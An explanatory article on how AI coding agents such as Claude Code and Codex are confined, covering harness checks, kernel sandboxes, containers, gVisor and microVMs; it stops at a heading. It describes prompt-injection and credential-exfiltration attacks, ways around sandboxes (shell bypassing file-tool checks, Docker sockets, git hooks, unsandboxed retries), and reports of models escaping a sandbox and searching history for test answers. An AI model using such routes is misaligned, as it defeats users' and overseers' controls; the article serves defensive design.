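# Choosing how to enforce limits on what AI agents can do

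## What does it mean to enforce a limit on what an AI agent can do?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model requests. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, reads and edits files on a developer's machine, runs commands, installs packages and calls services over the network. Unless someone restricts it, the agent has the same permissions as the person who started it, so it can delete any file or read any password that person can.

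Enforcing a limit on an AI agent means making the forbidden action fail regardless of what the model outputs. A sentence in the agent's instructions does not enforce a limit, because the action still succeeds whenever the model attempts it. Developers can instead limit the agent's processes through the operating system, run it in a container (a group of processes with its own view of files and network) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and filter its network traffic. "Sandbox" is a loose name for an environment restricted in any of these ways.

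### From the model's output to the kernel

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that personal-assistant agents run, and coding agents run the same one. The harness assembles a list of messages from its standing instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and sends the list to the model. The model returns structured output that names a tool and its arguments. The harness parses this output, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the longer list back. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its maximum number of steps.

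Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a deployment keeps failing, and the model outputs a shell command that reads a file of cloud credentials and posts the contents to a web address. The harness starts a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell starts a process for each program in the command. One of those processes makes a system call to open the credentials file. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, processes and devices. The kernel checks the file's permissions against the user the process runs as. That user is the developer, who is allowed to read the file, so the kernel opens it. Other system calls then open a network connection and send the credentials to the web address.

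The command could have been stopped at several points. Instructions or training might have kept the model from producing it. The harness could have checked it against a list of rules, or paused to show it to a person. Once the shell is running, the harness can no longer intervene, and only the kernel, a layer beneath the kernel, or a network filter can still block what the command does.

Instructions are the easiest of these limits to set, and the weakest. Pirch and colleagues note that the text files used to configure such agents only guide the model, so later text in the same conversation can override any security advice in them. Training helps a good deal. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Anthropic, reports that on one benchmark of attacks on agents, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5–6% when attackers had 100 adaptive tries. These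 rates are low, but attackers can retry, and Anthropic does not expect defences in the model ever to be 100% effective.

An approval prompt asks a person to permit an action before it runs. Its effectiveness depends on how well the person understands the command and how patiently they review it after dozens of prompts in a day. Anthropic saw attention slip within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

Checks in the harness are ordinary code, so persuasive wording does not change how they run. Their weakness is coverage. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that the access checks sat in individual tools. When the file tool refused to write to a path, the same write went through the shell. This is hard to fix from inside the harness, because a shell command is a small program and the harness has to predict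 from its text what it will do. The kernel needs no prediction, since it handles each operation as it happens. Some harnesses hand the judgement to a second model, but Li and colleagues found that the text this model judges includes text the agent controls. (Their tests used one underlying model in non-interactive runs of particular product versions, and they measured whether a boundary held, not how often attacks succeed.)

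Limits enforced by the kernel, a virtual machine or a network filter are outside the agent's control, but something has to switch them on. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that an injected prompt, or a user who clicks "approve" out of fatigue, can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. Even a sound kernel restriction can therefore depend on a decision made in the harness.

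A policy states what an agent may do, and a mechanism enforces it. "The agent may change files in the project folder and nowhere else" is a policy. A developer can write it into the prompt, build it into the file tool or have the kernel enforce it, but only the kernel will stop a shell command that changes files elsewhere. A strong mechanism can also enforce a careless policy, a mistake common enough to watch for. For example, a virtual machine protects nothing in the developer's home folder if the whole folder is mounted inside it with write access.

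### Why one boundary can serve against three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by where the harm starts. The user may misuse the agent, either maliciously or by running a destructive command they do not understand. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. It adds that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Outsiders may also attack, either by conventional means or by prompt injection.

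In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, or gives them to its user, so that the agent serves the attacker. The attack is usually indirect, with the instructions placed in a web page or a software project's README file that the model reads along with its other input. Li and colleagues compare this to the confused deputy, an old computer security problem in which untrusted input prompts a program to use authority it holds from someone else.

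An attacker can get malicious instructions to an agent directly through its user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt contained ordinary-looking setup steps, along with instructions for Claude Code to read the colleague's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences in the model are meant to detect departures from what the user wants, which is difficult when the instructions come from the user, as they did here.

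The credential-stealing command in the earlier example could come from a hurried developer who wants the key on another server, from the model treating the upload as a debugging step, or from an instruction in a README. A defence that judges intent has to distinguish between these cases, but a boundary doesn't because the operation is the same in all of them. For example, if the credentials never enter the agent's environment, nothing running there can send them out.

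The boundary applies regardless of the reason for an action, so it also blocks a developer who had a good reason to use the key. It doesn't protect what is inside it, so an agent confined to a project folder can still ruin the project. And it restrains a user only if someone else, such as a company's administrator, controls whether it is on.

### What the older theory asks of a mechanism

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem half a century ago, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any of those users might be hostile, and all of them could write and run arbitrary programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the Air Force, concluded that the defence had to be built into whatever controls how programs run. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to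 data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do.

Anderson set three requirements for such a check. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the program can alter is worthless. The system must always invoke it, and any program that runs with the check suspended becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for trusting it. The report applied these requirements to a Honeywell system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to analyse. Anderson also saw little chance of securing a system after it was built, which bears on when a developer should choose an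 agent's limits.

Li and colleagues grade agent defences against these requirements. Rules in a prompt meet none of them. Code in the harness that intercepts tool calls is tamper-proof and, on the paths it covers, impossible to bypass, but only partly verifiable. Sandboxes on the host machine meet all the requirements. The grade for sandboxes looks generous, because the paper counts a defence as verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance, whereas Anderson was worried about the size of the mechanism. A mainstream kernel today is many times larger than the Honeywell system he rejected.

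In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) offered eight design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Four of them come up often with agents.

The principle of least privilege is that a program should run with only the privileges its job needs. For a payroll program, someone can list those privileges in advance. But an agent's job changes with each request, and the model chooses each action as it goes, so it is hard to know which privileges the agent needs before watching it work.

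The principle of fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and listing what to permit. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this approach because it makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through, which nobody notices in normal use. A harness that blocks a list of dangerous commands is prone to this second kind of error, because there are many ways to delete a file and the list can miss some.

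Complete mediation, which is close to Anderson's "always invoked", means that the system checks every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and shutdown. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, which is what an "always allow" button on an approval prompt does.

Psychological acceptability means that people can routinely use a protection mechanism correctly. An approval prompt that interrupts every few seconds fails this requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder also observed that a mechanism that prevents mistakes but can be deliberately bypassed has little value as protection. Instructions to a model fit that description well, because they are useful against accidents but much less useful against an attacker.

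### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits on what can be enforced by mechanisms that watch a program as it runs and stop it before a step that would break the policy. He includes reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system protections in this class.

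Schneider treats a run of a program as a sequence of steps, and a policy as a condition on the set of all runs the program could produce. A monitor has much less to go on. It has one run, and only the part of it that has already happened. A policy it can enforce must therefore satisfy these conditions:

- It judges each run by itself. There is a test *p* such that the program complies exactly when *p*(σ) is true for every run σ.
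- A failure is final. If *p* is false for some opening stretch τ, it is false for every continuation of τ, because the monitor cannot count on later steps to put things right.
- A failure shows up in finite time. If *p* is false for a run σ, it is already false for some finite opening stretch of σ.

Policies that satisfy all of these are safety properties: they say that some definite bad thing never happens. Schneider's result is that a mechanism which only watches and stops can enforce safety properties and nothing else. It cannot even enforce all of them. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but no monitor can stop the clock. (Monitors that may also insert or suppress actions can go somewhat further.)

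The policy "no network connection after reading the key file" is close to Schneider's own example. To enforce it, the monitor needs a memory with two states. It starts in "not read" and moves to "read" when any of the agent's processes opens the key file. In "read", it stops any process that tries to open a connection. The violation is a specific event, and the monitor can stop it at the step where it would occur.

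Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep, and that the policy must cover them all. A connection opened before the read can still carry the key afterwards, so the rule ought to forbid sending, not just connecting. The two states also have to cover every process the agent starts, or one process could read the key and pass it to another that sends it.

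A mechanism with no memory can enforce a stricter policy, such as no access at all to the key file or to the network. Schneider shows that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but blocks some harmless runs. When developers cut off the network altogether, for example, package installs fail. He also shows that several monitors working together enforce all of their policies, so it makes sense to layer a kernel restriction with a network filter.

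A monitor cannot, in general, enforce the requirement that the code an agent writes is correct. While the agent is still working, no definite bad event has occurred, because it may fix a faulty line in the next step. Requiring that the agent never commit an incorrect program would define such an event, but to recognise it the monitor would have to work out what the program does on every possible input, and no general procedure can do that. Schneider places tools that reason about all of a program's possible runs, such as theorem provers, outside the class of monitors. A harness can enforce "no commit until the tests have passed", which is a safety property, but this is a much weaker guarantee because tests try only some inputs, and an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass.

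Similarly, the kernel can observe the processes, files and connections an action involves, but not its purpose. An agent opens the credentials file with the same system call whether it is fixing a deployment for the developer or stealing a key for an attacker. To the kernel, deleting a folder of temporary files differs from deleting the only copy of a week's work only in the path. Schneider called the operating system's vocabulary a coarse basis for specifying what access a program needs, one that often forces people to write policies that only approximate what they want. A kernel can't enforce "Do not leak our secrets" until somebody translates it into paths and addresses.

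## How do operating-system restrictions confine an agent's commands?

Operating-system restrictions are rules about files, network connections and system calls that the kernel enforces on a process and everything it starts. The harness translates the developer's policy into these rules and starts the agent's command under them. The harness itself usually runs without these restrictions.

macOS has a single framework for this, called Seatbelt. Linux has several separate features that developers combine: namespaces, which the program bubblewrap sets up, Landlock and seccomp. (Windows has different mechanisms again.)

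### Seatbelt profiles on macOS

Seatbelt takes a profile, a short text that lists what a process may do. Codex hands its profile to an Apple program, `sandbox-exec`, which applies it and then runs the command. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, gives a simplified profile for Codex's usual mode, with these rules:

- Refuse anything that no other rule allows.
- Allow reading any file.
- Allow writing inside the project folder.
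- Refuse writing to the project's `.git` and `.codex` folders.
- Refuse all network operations.

The write rules match those in OpenAI's *codex-core*, the README for Codex's main component. The kernel checks each operation against the profile. If a script tries to write to the developer's home folder, the kernel blocks the write because no rule allows it, and the script gets the error "Operation not permitted".

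A Seatbelt profile can set rules for file paths, network connections and some macOS services. Claude Code's profile, for example, blocks every connection except the one to a proxy on the same machine. Seatbelt cannot filter by domain name, so the proxy has to enforce rules such as "allow github.com".

### Namespaces and bubblewrap on Linux

A namespace gives a process its own version of something that all programs on the machine normally share. A mount namespace gives it its own arrangement of folders, and a network namespace gives it its own network interfaces, possibly none. Normally only an administrator can create these, but a process that first creates a user namespace gets administrator's powers inside it and can then create the others. Bubblewrap (the command is `bwrap`) sets up these namespaces and runs a command inside them.

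OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, the README for Codex's Linux helper, describes how Codex uses it. In outline:

1. Bubblewrap creates a user namespace and a process namespace, so the command cannot see the developer's other processes.
2. It mounts the whole disk read-only.
3. It mounts the project folder again at the same path, this time writable.
4. It mounts `.git` and `.codex` inside the project read-only, on top of the writable folder.
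5. If the network is off, it creates a network namespace with no link to the outside.
6. It mounts a fresh `/proc`, the folder where Linux lists running processes.
7. The helper sets a "no new privileges" flag, installs a seccomp filter on network calls and starts the command.

Because later mounts cover earlier ones, the rules can nest. Codex can make `/repo` writable, hide `/repo/a`, and make `/repo/a/b` writable again. Some policies are awkward to enforce because mounts need real paths. To keep a command from creating a `.codex` folder that doesn't exist yet, Codex mounts an empty device over the missing path. To hide every file that matches `*.env`, it searches for matches before the command starts and hides the ones it finds, so a matching file that appears later stays visible.

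A network namespace is cruder. It is either connected or not, and anything in between needs a proxy.

### Landlock and seccomp

With Landlock, a process gives the kernel a list of paths and the access it wants to keep for each, then gives up the rest. This requires neither administrator privileges nor namespaces. The command still has the ordinary view of the disk, but the kernel refuses operations that the list doesn't allow.

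Landlock has gained features over several versions, which Wang and Zheng (2026) describe in *Sandlock*, a paper on a sandbox they built with it. The first version had only file rules. The fourth added limits on ports for TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic. The sixth, in Linux 6.12, added limits on signals and on one kind of connection between local programs. Landlock does not cover UDP, the other common internet protocol, and its network rules cannot name a host. Its rules only grant access, and a grant on a folder covers everything beneath it, so exceptions such as a read-only `.git` inside a writable project are hard to express.

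Seccomp filters system calls. At each call, the kernel runs a small filter program that receives the call's number and the raw values of its arguments. This is enough to block a whole class of operation, such as creating a network socket or reading another process's memory. Seccomp cannot allow access to some files and block others by path, because an open call passes the memory address where the path is stored, and the filter cannot read the memory at that address. Developers therefore use seccomp alongside a mechanism that controls file access.

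Codex has changed which of these it uses. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details* listed Landlock and seccomp as the Linux sandbox. OpenAI made bubblewrap the default in March 2026, starting with version 0.115. Codex now runs the first copy of bubblewrap it finds on the machine, skipping any in the current folder, where an agent could have planted a fake. If it finds none, it uses the copy that ships with Codex.

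The automatic fallback is therefore another bubblewrap, not Landlock. Landlock is available only to users who set an option named `use_legacy_landlock`, and only for policies simple enough for the older design. An engineer at OpenAI warned that turning this option on everywhere would weaken the default sandbox and break some policies. Vaughan describes an automatic fallback to Landlock on older kernels, but this conflicts with OpenAI's own account. (Codex still accepts the command `codex sandbox landlock`, which doesn't help.)

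### Why child processes inherit the limits

A shell command rarely runs as a single process. For example, `npm test` may start a shell, which starts a test runner, which starts a compiler. The limits have to apply to all of these processes.

The kernel stores the restrictions with the process. When a process creates a child, the child gets the same Seatbelt profile, or the same namespaces, Landlock rules and seccomp filters, and keeps them even if it loads a different program. A process can add stricter Landlock rules or filters to itself, but it cannot remove the ones it has. The "no new privileges" flag stops programs such as `sudo`, which normally run with an administrator's rights no matter who starts them, from gaining those rights, so a process cannot use them to escape its restrictions.

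A restricted command may still be able to act through a process outside the sandbox, which did not inherit the command's restrictions. For example, the `docker` command, which manages containers, sends requests over a local socket to a background service that carries them out with its own, much wider access. Anthropic warns that allowing a sandboxed command to use Docker's socket effectively grants access to the whole host. On macOS, a similar risk comes from Apple Events, messages that one program uses to control another. A command that can send Apple Events can launch applications outside the sandbox, so Claude Code blocks these messages by default.

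A command can also leave a file for an unrestricted program to run later. Git hooks are scripts in a project's `.git/hooks` folder that Git runs automatically, for example at each commit. If a sandboxed command could edit one, the developer's next commit in an ordinary terminal would run the edited script with the developer's full permissions. Both products therefore protect the hooks, even though the hooks are inside the writable project.

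### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on. A user can do so with the `/sandbox` command, and an administrator can require it for a whole organisation. Once it is on, these are the defaults:

- **Reading:** Commands can read almost the entire computer, credential files included.
- **Writing:** Commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Inside those, the sandbox still protects Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files, and Git's hooks and configuration.
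- **Network:** Commands have no direct connection. They can reach the network only through a proxy, whose list of allowed domains starts empty. In the ordinary manual mode, Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new domain.

The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules in the harness, as do the tool servers that Claude Code starts on the user's machine. A sandbox rule that stops the shell from reading a file therefore does not stop the Read tool, which is the reverse of the gap that Li and colleagues found between file tools and the shell.

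For convenience, two other defaults let commands run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to retry it outside. In manual mode, the user is prompted to approve the retry unless a permission rule already allows the command. An organisation that treats the sandbox as a security requirement should turn off both behaviours in the settings.

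Codex turns its sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it recommends a mode called `workspace-write` for folders under version control and a read-only mode for others. The `workspace-write` defaults are:

- **Reading:** Commands can read the whole disk, as the read-only mount on Linux and the read rule in Vaughan's macOS profile both imply.
- **Writing:** Commands can write to the current folder and temporary folders. The project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders are read-only.
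- **Network:** Off. A command that needs it requires approval.

Codex's sandbox protects all of `.git`, while Claude Code's protects only the parts that can lead to code running. A commit writes to `.git`, so an agent can commit from inside Claude Code's sandbox but has to leave Codex's to do it. The two sandboxes also differ in scope. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the boundary as covering Codex's built-in file operations as well as the commands it starts.

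### Five operations by one test script

Suppose a developer asks the agent to run a project's tests, and a malicious package has altered the test script. The script reads the source code, writes a build file, reads the developer's SSH key (a file that lets its holder log in to other machines), edits a Git hook and opens a connection to an unfamiliar server. The developer has switched on Claude Code's sandbox in manual mode, or is running Codex in `workspace-write`, and has left all other settings at their defaults.

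| Operation | What decides on macOS | What decides on Linux | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `src/cart.js` | Seatbelt's read rule | Bubblewrap's mount of the disk | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Write `build/cart.js` | Seatbelt's write rule for the project | Bubblewrap's writable mount of the project | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Seatbelt's read rule | Bubblewrap's mount of the disk | Succeeds | Succeeds |
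| Edit `.git/hooks/pre-commit` | Seatbelt's refusal for protected paths | Bubblewrap's read-only mount over the path | Fails | Fails |
| Connect to an unfamiliar server | Seatbelt's network rule | The empty network namespace, plus a seccomp filter in Codex | Fails if direct; waits for the user if sent through the proxy | Fails |

The script can read the SSH key, because the sandbox allows reads everywhere and the script runs as the developer, who owns the key. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) claims that with sandboxing a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys". Under the default settings, this is true only in the sense that the network limit stops the script from sending the key off the machine.

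This protection is limited because the script can print the key, and the harness will then add the output to the model's conversation. The model could then include the key in a request through Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which is outside the sandbox, if the permission rules or the user allow the request. A later command could also send the key out once the user has approved a domain that accepts uploads.

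Making the key unreadable is safer. In Claude Code, a user can list `~/.ssh` as a path that sandboxed commands may not read, or block all reads outside the working folders. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a similar `deny` rule for Codex, in a feature still in beta. These rules may break commands that legitimately use the key, such as `git push` over SSH, which is presumably why neither tool blocks these reads by default.

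### Sandlock: adding decisions while a command runs

In all of these designs, the kernel's rules are fixed before the command starts. This suits a policy like "never write outside the project", but not one that depends on what the command has done so far. For example, a command that installs packages and then runs tests needs the network for the first step but may not need it for the second.

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock to handle both kinds of policy on a developer's own Linux machine. They wanted it to start in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights and to let the harness tighten the rules while a command runs. They also wanted to be able to give each stage of a task different limits and to discard a command's file changes afterwards.

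Sandlock enforces each rule at the earliest point where it can do so reliably. For rules with a fixed answer, such as which folders are writable, it uses Landlock and seccomp, which the kernel applies without outside help. For the rest, Sandlock uses a seccomp feature that pauses a system call and notifies a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. The supervisor can inspect the call and then allow it, refuse it or carry it out on the command's behalf.

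A command can change the arguments of a paused call after the supervisor has checked them. If the supervisor approves a connection's destination and lets the kernel continue, the kernel reads the destination again from the command's memory, where another thread of the same command may have changed it. Sandlock avoids this by copying the destination once, checking the copy and making the connection itself from that copy. Before the harness examines a new program's arguments, Sandlock freezes every process that could alter them. If it can't do this safely, it refuses the call.

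With this feature, a harness can cut off the network when the test runner starts. It cannot directly enforce the policy from Schneider's work, "no network after reading the key file", because Sandlock omits file paths from the events it shows the harness, to avoid the same kind of race. A developer could get much the same effect by splitting the job into stages and giving the stage that can read the key no network access, but Sandlock does not check the data that the stages pass through a pipe.

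Wang and Zheng measured the overhead on a laptop-class processor running Linux 6.18. Over 20 runs of a trivial command, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the median run time. Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. The paper also lists about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and a similar tool, but the tests it describes cover only Sandlock, Docker and an unrestricted machine. An agent may run dozens of short commands in a minute, so a delay of a few hundred milliseconds on each would be noticeable.

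After startup, Sandlock's overhead depends on how often the supervisor intervenes. Redis, a common database, handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the noise. Under Docker, it reached about 76% of the unrestricted rate. When the supervisor had to handle every network message, a round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, still negligible compared with a call to a language model. The paper doesn't report the overhead for a large build whose file changes Sandlock captures. Such a build would involve the supervisor far more often and is closer to what coding agents do.

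The evidence that Sandlock confines commands is weaker. Wang and Zheng ran ten fixed checks, such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to an unlisted host, and all ten came out as the policy required. These checks show that the rules work in simple cases, but not that they withstand an attacker. Sandlock also relies on the kernel having no exploitable bugs, as do Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock when used on their own. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for hostile code from several customers on one machine.

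### Why the restrictions may not work inside a container

Many developers already run their tools in containers, where the Linux sandbox often fails to start. Bubblewrap has to create namespaces and mount folders, but containers are commonly configured to stop the processes inside them from creating namespaces, since that would give them access to parts of the kernel that the container is meant to close off. The configuration may also block the seccomp operations that Codex needs.

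The same failure can occur without a container. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 uses a security system called AppArmor to restrict the creation of user namespaces. Anthropic and OpenAI tell users to load a profile that exempts bubblewrap. OpenAI suggests lifting the restriction for every program on the machine only as a last resort.

Sometimes only part of the setup fails. For example, an unprivileged container may block mounting a fresh `/proc`. Codex's helper can skip that step, and Claude Code has a setting, `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, that reuses the container's existing `/proc`. Commands can then read information about other processes in the container. Anthropic says the setting considerably weakens security and advises using it only when the container already provides the isolation the user needs.

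If Codex's sandbox can't run, OpenAI advises configuring the container to provide the isolation and then starting Codex inside it with `--sandbox danger-full-access`, which turns the sandbox off. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then send out anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted repositories. OpenAI's example container includes a firewall with a list of permitted destinations, as well as bubblewrap, which lets Codex keep its sandbox on if the container grants the necessary permissions.

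Without the inner sandbox, the container may still keep the SSH key out of the test script's reach, provided nobody mounts the home folder in it, but nothing protects `.git/hooks`. If the container shares the project folder with the host, as development containers usually do, the script can edit the hook, and the developer's next commit outside the container will run it.

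## What do containers and virtual machines add, and what do they cost?

Containers and virtual machines change which files and kernel an agent's commands can reach. Under the default settings of Claude Code's or Codex's sandbox, a command can read the SSH key on the developer's own disk. In a container, it can reach only the files that someone has put in or mounted. In a virtual machine, it also runs on a separate kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself give an attacker control of the host.

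Suppose a project's test runner opens the file `src/cart.js`. It makes the same system call in every design, but each design relies on different code to handle that call.

### How each design opens the file

In an ordinary container, such as a Docker container, the call goes straight to the host's kernel. The kernel runs the container's seccomp filter, looks up the path in the container's mount namespace, checks the permissions and returns a file descriptor, a number the program uses to refer to the open file. Codex uses the same kernel features through bubblewrap. In both cases, isolation depends on there being no exploitable flaws in the parts of the host's kernel that the filter leaves reachable. Linux has over 300 system calls. A developer can tighten the filter for a program that needs only a few of them, but a coding agent may run any compiler or package manager, so its filter has to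 allow many more. The gVisor project describes a program in this position as "only one system call away from host compromise".

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel in between. This is the Sentry, an ordinary process on the host that reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. With the current defaults, the file opens as follows:

1. A component called Systrap intercepts the test runner's call and passes it to the Sentry.
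2. The Sentry looks up the path in its own tables. If the file exists only in the sandbox's memory, the Sentry opens it without involving the host.
3. If the file is on the host's disk, the Sentry makes its own open call, starting from a folder that a helper process, the gofer, opened for it earlier.
4. The host's kernel checks this call against the Sentry's seccomp filter and opens the file.
5. The Sentry records the result and gives the test runner a descriptor of its own.

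At steps 1 and 2, the Sentry is the code that must withstand attack. An attacker who takes it over still needs a flaw in the host's kernel, and can look for one only through the calls that the Sentry's filter permits. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) counted 211 system calls that the Sentry offered to programs and only 55 that it made to the host. The 55 did not include opening a file, because gVisor's engineers considered that a common route of attack. The Sentry had to send each request to the gofer, which opened the file.

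That changed in June 2023. Ranjan (2023) explains in *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* that the Sentry now opens files itself, under a filter that stops it from following symbolic links (files that point to other paths). The Sentry also gained the gofer's power to override file permissions. Ranjan maintains that this does not compromise security, but acknowledges that gVisor now depends less on its filter and more on the host kernel's isolation of files.

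In a microVM, the test runner's call goes to the guest kernel, a complete Linux kernel inside the virtual machine, which looks up the path and checks the permissions. If the file's contents are already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel returns them without involving the host. Otherwise it sends a request to a virtual disk, and the processor switches from the guest to the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines. On Linux this is KVM, part of the host's kernel. KVM passes the request to a virtual machine monitor, a process that imitates the guest's hardware. The monitor then reads the data from a disk image with an ordinary system call.

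Amazon's Firecracker is a monitor that runs small virtual machines. Kata Containers also uses small virtual machines, but lets Docker or Kubernetes manage them as if they were containers. In both, a flaw in the guest kernel lets an attacker control only the guest. To get out, the attacker needs a flaw in the processor's virtualisation, KVM, the monitor or the parts of the host's kernel that the monitor uses.

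A full virtual machine opens the file by the same route, but its monitor imitates a whole computer. Every imitated device adds code that a hostile guest can send bad requests to. QEMU, a widely used monitor, has well over a million lines of C, though no single machine uses all of them. Firecracker, another monitor, had about 50,000 lines of Rust when it came out in 2018. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, limited Firecracker's imitated devices to a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine.

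The stronger argument for virtual machines over gVisor is that hardware enforces the boundary and the agent can reach less of the host's code. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) gives a different reason. It rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than that of Kata, which uses virtual machines, because gVisor relies on the host's operating system. But virtual machines on Linux rely on it too, through KVM and the virtual machine monitor. The gVisor project calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation but objects to their overhead.

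### Start-up time and memory

The published start-up times are only roughly comparable because they come from different machines and the timing stopped at different points. Young and colleagues created and destroyed containers through Docker 18.09 on a 16-core server running Ubuntu 16.04. AWS timed Firecracker on an i3.metal, a physical server it rents out whole. The QEMU time is one programmer's informal estimate, from jvns.ca's *Firecracker* (2021). Lin summarises the memory measurements in a 2020 paper on Firecracker.

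| Design | Time | Memory overhead | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | 1.01 s to create and destroy | Not given | Young and colleagues |
| gVisor | 1.12–1.18 s to create and destroy | 15 MB (design target) | Young and colleagues |
| Firecracker | Under 125 ms to start | About 3 MB, plus the guest's own memory | AWS; Lin |
| Full virtual machine (QEMU) | At least 20 s to start | About 131 MB, plus the guest's own memory | jvns.ca; Lin |

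The eightfold difference in start-up time overstates Firecracker's speed advantage over a container. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up time in its own tests to Docker, and Firecracker's measurement ends when the guest launches its first program, before any of the agent's tools have loaded. The figures also don't apply to other microVMs. Docker warns that Docker Sandboxes, its product for coding agents, uses a different monitor with different overheads.

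Start-up time matters most if the harness creates a new environment for every command. Wang and Zheng have this case in mind when they object to setting up a container for a 50-millisecond Python call. A harness can instead keep one virtual machine running for the whole session. Ghosh (2026) did this with Firecracker in *Tracekit Box*, and a simple command sent to a running machine took 0.06 seconds, including the time for a separate program to approve or refuse it.

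Memory use is harder to reduce. A virtual machine needs memory for a second kernel, and the host usually sets aside a fixed amount for each machine. gVisor can instead take memory from the host and return it as the agent's needs change.

### Running costs

gVisor does not interfere with ordinary processor instructions, so a program that mostly calculates runs at nearly full speed. System calls, files and network traffic are slower. In the 2019 tests, a simple system call took 0.63 microseconds under gVisor and 0.29 in an ordinary container. Opening and closing a file on the host took 518 microseconds instead of 2.4, because of the trip through the gofer. At those rates, a build that opens 10,000 files would spend about five seconds opening them, compared with 0.02 seconds in an ordinary container. Importing a Python module usually took two to four times as long.

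Those tests predate two large changes. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) introduced a faster way to intercept system calls on machines without virtualisation. Ranjan found that letting the Sentry open files directly more than halved the time to look up a file's details, though the gain on more realistic workloads was about 12%.

The overhead of gVisor can be small in production. Engineers at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, reported on gVisor's blog (2021) that 70% of their applications had less than 1% overhead, and another 25% had less than 3%. They had tuned gVisor for those applications, so a coding agent's builds may have higher overhead.

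*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that, for agents in healthcare, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20–40% slower. The paper dismisses the file overhead because the agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, which takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. That is reasonable for an agent that mostly calls outside services. But a coding agent running a ten-minute test suite is waiting for the tests, so slow file access could add minutes.

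Benchmarks of file access can also mislead. In August 2026, a user who tried to repeat gVisor's disk tests reported on the project's mailing list, in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, that gVisor was five to six times faster than an ordinary container. gVisor adds software between a program and the same disk, so the test was probably measuring something else, such as a cache. A team choosing between these designs would learn more by timing its own build.

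Some programs may also fail under gVisor, because they cannot use Linux features that the Sentry lacks. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, compared gVisor with ordinary containers more than 74,000 times on code execution and testing. gVisor caused problems in about 1.7% of the test cases, and the engineers say they have fixed them. Tencent now runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents.

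MicroVMs have few such problems because the guest runs real Linux, but their virtual devices reduce performance. According to Lin's summary, Firecracker reached about 13,000 small disk reads per second, and its network throughput was 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 on the host. The network limit is unlikely to noticeably slow a coding agent, but the disk limit might slow a large build.

### Starting sandboxes in advance

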